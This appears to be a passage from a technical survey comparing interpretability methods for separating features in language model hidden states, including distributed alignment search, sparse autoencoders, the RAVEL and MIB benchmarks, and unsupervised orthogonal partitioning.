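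A direction can be the right one even if it includes a component that later layers ignore. If the two states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and later layers use only the second coordinate, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 turns one real state into the other. Swapping the second coordinate alone also works. In the illusory case, the swap produces a state that no real input produces, and neither coordinate works alone. Researchers can check for both differences, so the objection seems to me a reason to run extra tests rather than to give up DAS.

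The correlation Boguraev and Mahowald report does not by itself rule out the illusion. In the illusory example, real states also differ along the learned direction, because they differ in the unused coordinate.

DAS uses a rotation to map hidden states to features, but the general theory of such interventions permits any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, an interchange test with no restriction on the map can align any network with any algorithm. Roughly, if every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can label the states so that each "swap" produces a state that gives the desired output. In their experiments, such maps achieved perfect scores even on language models with random weights.

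Orthogonality therefore has a second use here, because restricting the map to a rotation keeps the test from becoming trivial. It doesn't remove that concern entirely, since a single direction in GPT-2 has 768 adjustable numbers and Boguraev and Mahowald trained theirs on 400 pairs. Results on new phrases and the reversed-label control are important for this reason.

### Following two subspaces through the network

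A different approach leaves the hidden state unchanged and traces what each part of it contributes. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a hidden state into components and carries each one through the remaining layers. It holds the attention scores and the activations of the feedforward units at their values from the normal run, and divides each unit's output among the components, so the components always add up to the original state. The network never receives an artificial state, so the method cannot activate a dormant pathway.

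Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the language of a prompt from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. They called the subspace the classifier used the language subspace and everything orthogonal to it the semantic subspace. They split the states at layer 15, followed both parts to the output and looked at the words each part favoured. When prompts in English, French and German asked for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the semantic part favoured "Dutch" or "Holland". The language part favoured small words and fragments in the language of the prompt, such as "nicht" in German and "de" in French.

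The two subspaces are orthogonal by construction. A classifier for a few languages also uses only a few of the 4,096 dimensions, so we would expect the rest to contain the facts. The contents of the language part are more informative, and they are less purely linguistic in a second example, from Qwen2 7B. When the model was asked where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died, the semantic part favoured "Minneapolis" in French and German, but not in English. The language part for English favoured "San" and "New", which look like the beginnings of city names.

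Holding the attention scores and activations fixed also excludes the non-linear mixing that makes interventions necessary. In the example with ReLU(a + b − 1), this method would divide the unit's output between a and b but would not show that removing either one sets the output to zero. To test causal separation, one could swap the language component between two prompts, recompute everything downstream, and check whether the model gives the same answer in the other language.

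## How other disentanglement methods compare

Methods for finding separate features tend to come with their own tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) compares several methods on the same task in the same model. Each method has to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. This tests causal separation directly, although most of the attributes are facts about the world rather than linguistic features.

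### One attribute of one city

Suppose a researcher has found a candidate subspace for continent. The model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". An interchange intervention takes the hidden state for "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city" and copies the part in the subspace over the same part of the hidden state for "Paris". If the output changes to "Asia", the subspace controls the continent. The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the output as "French". If the output becomes "Japanese", the subspace also controls language.

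The benchmark turns these outcomes into three scores:

- Cause is the percentage of swaps that give the target attribute the other entity's value.
- Iso (for isolation) is the percentage of swaps that leave another attribute at its original value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%. Its Disentangle score would be about 50%, so a similar score is no evidence of separation.

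Ordinary DAS learns which subspace to swap by training for Cause alone. Huang and colleagues proposed multi-task DAS, which also makes the same swap in prompts about each of the other attributes during training and adds a loss that rises if the original answer becomes less likely. In the Paris example, a continent subspace that makes "French" less likely gets a higher loss than one that doesn't.

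Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, using entities and prompts for which the model usually gave the right answer. These are the Disentangle scores (%), averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole hidden state | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
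| PCA | Labels pick principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Labels pick dictionary units | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Labels train a subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask | Interventions pick original dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | As above, with the loss for other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Interventions train a subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | As above, with the loss for other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

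The adversarial probe comes from work on linear erasure and searches for the subspace whose removal most impairs a linear classifier's prediction of the attribute. On new entities, neither this probe nor the SAE did better than an intervention with no effect. The SAE's swaps often had almost no effect. For the language of a city, they had an Iso score of 91.8% and a Cause score of 5.0%.

High probe accuracy did not guarantee control over the model's answers. At layer 7, a linear probe identified the continent of a new city 96% of the time. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the adversarial probe's continent subspace at layer 16, using the setting with the best overall score, the continent changed in only 21.0% of cases.

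For cities, the extra loss in multi-task DAS raised Iso from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. Cities account for most of multi-task DAS's advantage over ordinary DAS on new entities. Its Disentangle score was higher by 11.3 points for cities, about 5 for laureates and 4 for occupations. The score was unchanged for physical objects and slightly lower for verbs.

### Attributes that stayed together

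None of the methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent did separate. All five supervised methods (the adversarial probe, both masks and both kinds of DAS) had trouble with the same pairs despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. Correlation is a plausible reason for country and language, but Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as only weakly correlated. Those two do share possible answers, since both are numbers.

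Because the Iso score is an average, it can hide such a pair. A city has six attributes, so a latitude swap that always changed longitude too but left the other four alone would still have an Iso score of 80%.

Some of the entanglement comes from the wording of the answers. Shanghai's time zone is written "Asia/Shanghai", which includes the continent, so an intervention that changes the continent can hardly leave the time zone unchanged. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

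Separation increased with depth, at least for the country attribute. Multi-task DAS found a subspace that changed the country fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but Iso was only about 50% at layer 8 and rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. One explanation is that the state at layer 8 mainly identifies the city, so swapping part of it affects everything the model later retrieves about that city.

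### Does a clean swap require right angles?

Multi-task DAS learns a separate subspace for each attribute, and none of its losses makes these subspaces orthogonal to each other. Swapping 4% of the dimensions was enough for a high score, but for most attributes the best results came from larger subspaces, of 512 or 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most two 2,048-dimensional subspaces that are orthogonal to each other.

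As with erasure, an orthogonal projection can swap all of one feature and none of another only if the network represents the two at right angles. Otherwise, the swap moves part of the second feature or leaves part of the first behind.

A partial swap may still be enough to change the model's answer, since that only requires a different word to become the most likely. But a low DAS score could mean either that the model can't vary one attribute without the other, or that it represents them along directions too far from orthogonal for an orthogonal swap to separate. An oblique projection could distinguish these two cases.

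### Verbs

Verbs are the most linguistic of the five entity types. Their attributes are definition, pronunciation, past tense and third-person singular. These are the methods' scores (%) on verbs held out from training.

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 97.6 |
| Pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 25.0 | 89.5 |
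| Past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Third-person singular | 85.8 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 85.4 |

For the past tense, ordinary DAS seems to have found a subspace that identifies the whole verb. If a swap turns "walk" into "run", the past tense changes from "walked" to "ran" as intended, but the singular also changes from "walks" to "runs". Multi-task DAS avoided this side effect by changing almost nothing. No method scored above 52% on new verbs.

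Pronunciation separated to some extent when the verbs were familiar and only the prompts were new. Multi-task DAS changed pronunciation in 44.0% of cases, with an Iso score of 84.3%, but the method's average Disentangle score for verbs was still only 53.8%.

The task tests what the past tense of a verb is and never varies the tense of a word in a sentence, so these results don't show that grammar and word meaning share a subspace. Success would mean making the model give "ran" as the past tense of "walk" while still giving "walks" as its singular. The model can work out regular forms from the verb itself, so it doesn't need to store them separately. A more relevant test would swap tense between "walked" and "runs" and check that each verb stays the same.

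The verb data also contain an extreme case of the memorisation that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure. Linear probes for past tense scored 100% on new prompts with familiar verbs but 0% on new verbs, because almost every verb has its own past form.

### The same test on newer models

SAEs were at a disadvantage in the first RAVEL experiments because they were fairly small and a classifier chose their units without reference to the model's behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, removed both handicaps by using large public SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B and training a mask on interventions to choose the units. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so an intervention with no effect again scores about 50%. The scores are percentages of correct answers at the best layer.

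| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on original dimensions | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask on SAE units | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole hidden state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

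DAS was best in every column. SAE units did better than the original dimensions by one point in two columns and worse by 2 to 9 points in the others. As in Llama2-7B, country and language were harder to isolate than continent.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, which is closer to grammar, GPT-2 has to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the repeated name's identity from its position. Their score is the squared error in predicting how a swap shifts the model's preference between the names, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.35 for a mask on the original dimensions, but for position the two were almost equal (2.20 and 2.22). Some of the separation was already present between whole attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words.

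Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained multi-task DAS to isolate one of the difficult attributes, the language of a city, in Llama-3.1 8B. Only 14.3% of swaps on held-out data gave the right answer. To find out where the method worked, they tried swaps between all pairs of inputs in both directions and looked for groups in which nearly every pair succeeded. Only about 10% of all pairs succeeded, but the success rate was about 98% within each of two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities.

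Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated language by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. This may overstate what the method achieved. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap with no effect would also count as a success. The high success rates within each group could therefore occur even if the subspace had almost no control over language.

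The 14.3% is not directly comparable with the 70% that Mueller and colleagues report for language in the same model, because the tests differ. If every answer that should have stayed the same did so, an overall score of 70% would mean that only 40% of the intended changes succeeded. In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS showed the same weakness on new prompts, with an Iso score of 90.3% for language but a Cause score of only 20.0%.

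### Sparse autoencoders

DAS finds only what a researcher has already thought to look for. An SAE learns a dictionary of units without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what the units represent. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained computes

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where f contains the activations of 16,384 units and ĥ is an approximation of the hidden state h. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the sum of the activations, which favours explanations with few active units.

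Sparsity can lead an SAE to directions that are not orthogonal. In the earlier example, a network writes two features along (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), which are 60° apart. When only the second feature is present, with value 1, a unit along its writing direction can reconstruct the state with an activation of 1. Two orthogonal units along the axes would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, so a sparsity penalty on total activation is lower for the pair along the writing directions.

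Each unit has a reading direction, its row of W₁, and a writing direction, its column of W₂. An SAE usually has more units than the hidden state has dimensions, so the units can't all be orthogonal and the two directions generally differ. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the average cosine between a unit's two directions was 0.57, an angle of about 55°. The two directions differed more for units whose writing directions overlapped more with those of other units. Changing a unit's activation is therefore an oblique intervention, which could in principle separate two features whose writing directions are 60° apart. DAS lacks this theoretical advantage but did better than SAEs in both benchmarks.

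One reason may be that SAEs don't rebuild the hidden state exactly, so swapping units can also introduce an error. Another is that the dictionary depends on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Their units matched less well as the dictionary grew, though longer training improved the match. Two researchers with the same model and data could therefore find different units for the same attribute.

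Newer SAEs have done better on a version of the RAVEL test, described in *AdaptiveK* (2025), in which trained probes choose the units for each attribute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Disentangle score of 71.7% for one type of SAE for Gemma-2 2B, with 69.8% on Cause and 73.6% on Iso. An intervention with no effect would get a Disentangle score of 50%, well below this result, so dictionary units can separate attributes to some degree. The score can't be compared directly with the 60.1% for multi-task DAS, because the two come from different models and different versions of the test.

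### Dictionaries with a penalty for overlap

Several groups have added orthogonality penalties to SAE training. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between the units' writing directions, according to *MetaSAEs* (2026). It compares only units within the same chunk of the dictionary to save computation. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty, based on the squared dot products between writing directions, so that a researcher can change one feature with little effect on the others.

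Average overlap leaves little room for improvement. For n unit-length directions in d dimensions, the mean squared cosine between pairs can't be lower than

(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

The directions of 16,384 units in 4,096 dimensions must have a typical cosine of at least 0.0135, and random directions already achieve 0.0156. A penalty can therefore mainly change the few pairs with unusually high cosines, and in some of those pairs the model may really write related features in similar directions.

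*MetaSAEs* criticises OrtSAE for treating all pairs of units alike. Its own method trains a second, smaller SAE on the units of the first and penalises any unit that the second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. For example, a unit for French verbs would incur a penalty if a part for "French" and a part for "verb" could replace it. OrtSAE's penalty on that unit would depend on its angle to each of the other units.

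*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* penalises a different overlap, between the reading direction of one unit and the writing direction of another. This better suits the goal of isolated changes. When this overlap is zero, a change along one unit's writing direction has no effect on the value read for the other, even if the two writing directions are only 60° apart. The penalty can't reach zero for more units than there are dimensions. In practice, it greatly reduced the number of units that never became active.

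Less overlap has not so far led to better causal separation. *C²R* (2026) compared its own penalty with OrtSAE's on two common faults of SAEs. In feature splitting, several narrow units replace one general unit. In feature absorption, a narrow unit takes over some of the cases where a general unit should be active. *C²R*'s penalty reduced both faults more than OrtSAE's did, but SAEs trained with *C²R*'s penalty only matched ordinary SAEs on RAVEL.

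Overlap can also help reveal when units mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and varied how many units could be active at once. When this number was too high or too low, units mixed correlated features, and their writing directions overlapped more. The average overlap was smallest at the correct number. A researcher could use this to choose the setting, but only if training does not penalise overlap directly, because a penalty could keep overlap low even when units still mix features.

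### Splitting the whole space without labels

An SAE produces thousands of single directions, whereas an orthogonal structural probe finds subspaces with many dimensions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents a method for finding such subspaces without labels. The method rotates the hidden states, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and trains the rotation so that each state is close to some other state within each block.

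A small example shows why this can work. Suppose two independent features each take the value 1 or −1, so the hidden states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each block has one coordinate. On the original axes, every state has a neighbour with the same value in each block, so the nearest-neighbour distances are all 0. After a 45° rotation, the first coordinate takes the values √2, 0, 0 and −√2, and the second takes the same values in a different order. The nearest-neighbour distances, added over the two blocks, then average 1.41 per state, so minimising the distance recovers the original axes.

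Huang and Hahn expect language models to have this structure because many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". The directions for such alternatives can overlap, since no two are active at once, but independent groups of features should be kept apart. In an artificial network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, training put the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, and the method found both.

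Huang and Hahn determine the number and size of the blocks during training. They start with small blocks of equal size and estimate the mutual information between them, a measure of how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about another. When the mutual information between two blocks stays above a threshold, they merge the two and continue training.

Huang and Hahn tested the blocks in GPT-2 on five pieces of information whose role in the model was already known, such as the previous word or the position of a repeated name. They swapped one block at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks, on a scale from 0 (all blocks matter equally) to 1. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of SAE units, 0.38 for the better of two PCA baselines, and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, they chose their method's settings based on its results on these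 tests, and the clusters of SAE units did better on two of the five before any adjustment for block size or variance.

The content of the blocks was often easy to recognise. For one occurrence of the word "a", different blocks in the same layer encoded the current word, its position in the text, the previous word ("under") and the topic. The block that encoded the current word did so across inputs.

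Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. Given a prompt saying that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model can complete the same sentence with "Literature", from the prompt, or with "Physics", from training. Swapping one block of 256 dimensions interfered with the answer from training, while swapping another block of 64 dimensions interfered with the answer from the prompt. The two routes seem to be causally separate, although Huang and Hahn caution that nobody knows the full mechanism behind either.

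This method assumes orthogonality, as does Saha and colleagues' method with fixed blocks. The results therefore support the claim that useful orthogonal blocks exist, but they can't show that the model's own features are orthogonal. The smallest possible block in these experiments had 32 dimensions, so a feature that needs only one or two would share its block with others. Huang and Hahn also could not clearly interpret some of the small blocks.

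### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that methods without labels can't identify the factors that generated the data unless the researcher makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

The simplest case has two independent factors, u₁ and u₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Some unknown function turns them into the data. Define

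v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

Like u₁ and u₂, v₁ and v₂ are independent and have standard normal distributions. A second function that converts v₁ and v₂ back to u₁ and u₂ and then applies the original function produces exactly the same data. So if u₁ and u₂ are the true factors, a method could return v₁ and v₂ instead and explain the data equally well, even though changing either true factor changes both v₁ and v₂.

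The theorem extends this to any independent factors with a continuous distribution. One can stretch each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate the factors together, and then undo the stretching. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that if a learned representation is disentangled with respect to one set of factors, it is completely entangled with respect to another set that fits the data equally well.

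Each method in this section relies on an assumption that excludes some of these alternatives. SAEs assume that few features are active at once, so most rotated dictionaries have a higher loss. Huang and Hahn assume that the right map is a rotation and that features fall into independent, mutually exclusive groups. In the four-state example, the original axes can be identified because each feature takes only two values. If both features had standard normal distributions, every rotation would give equally close neighbours on average, and the method could not distinguish between them. Probes and DAS avoid the problem by using labels or expected outputs.

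A method's assumption has to hold in the model, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee that. Locatello and colleagues found that methods usually achieved the property their loss encouraged, but without labels they couldn't tell which of the resulting models were well disentangled. Better disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the amount of data needed to learn later tasks. Huang and colleagues cite this work to explain why PCA and SAEs had the lowest scores on RAVEL.

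### Training a model to keep features apart

Researchers can also build a model with separate features. In *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a model that represents each sentence with two variables, one for syntax and one for meaning.

An ordinary reconstruction loss would not determine which information belongs in which variable, so the method adds losses based on paraphrases and word order. Paraphrases share a meaning but often differ in structure. If the model has to rebuild "The cat was chased by the dog" using the meaning variable from "The dog chased the cat", that variable is useful only for what the sentences have in common. The word-order loss trains the syntax variable to predict where each word goes, which requires information about structure.

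Chen and colleagues tested how well the variables captured similarity in meaning and in syntax. Multiple losses improved the separation, and the model with the best syntactic and semantic representations was also the most disentangled. The reliability of the second finding depends on the measure of disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later evaluation of unsupervised methods, found that whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

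The experiment shows that a model can encode syntax and meaning largely separately. It gives no evidence that BERT or Llama does so, since their training included no such losses. Saha and colleagues also used paraphrases, but they trained only a map from the hidden states of existing models, so their result depends on what those models had learned.

The table compares these methods with the ones from earlier sections.

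| Method | Supervision | Constraint | Evidence it can give | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal structural probes | Annotated trees | All tasks share one rotation | Probes can read features from orthogonal subspaces | The model may not use those subspaces |
| Linear erasure | Labels for a feature | No linear trace of the feature remains | Behaviour changes when the feature is missing | Related features can suffer, and non-linear traces can remain |
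| DAS | Expected outputs after a swap | Orthogonal projection | A subspace controls a behaviour | The swap can change other features |
| Multi-task DAS | As for DAS, plus outputs that should stay the same | Orthogonal projection | A subspace controls one attribute and spares others | The swap can have almost no effect |
| SAEs | None, but labels often select the units | Few active units | Single units track or control a feature | Units vary between training runs and can split or mix features |
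| SAEs with an overlap penalty | As for SAEs | Few active units with little overlap | As for SAEs | Less overlap may not improve causal separation |
| Unsupervised orthogonal partition | None | Orthogonal blocks | The effects of a feature concentrate in a few blocks | Features at other angles or in very small subspaces don't fit the blocks |
| Disentangled training | Paraphrases and word order | Separate variables for syntax and meaning | A model can keep the features apart | The result doesn't carry over to existing models |
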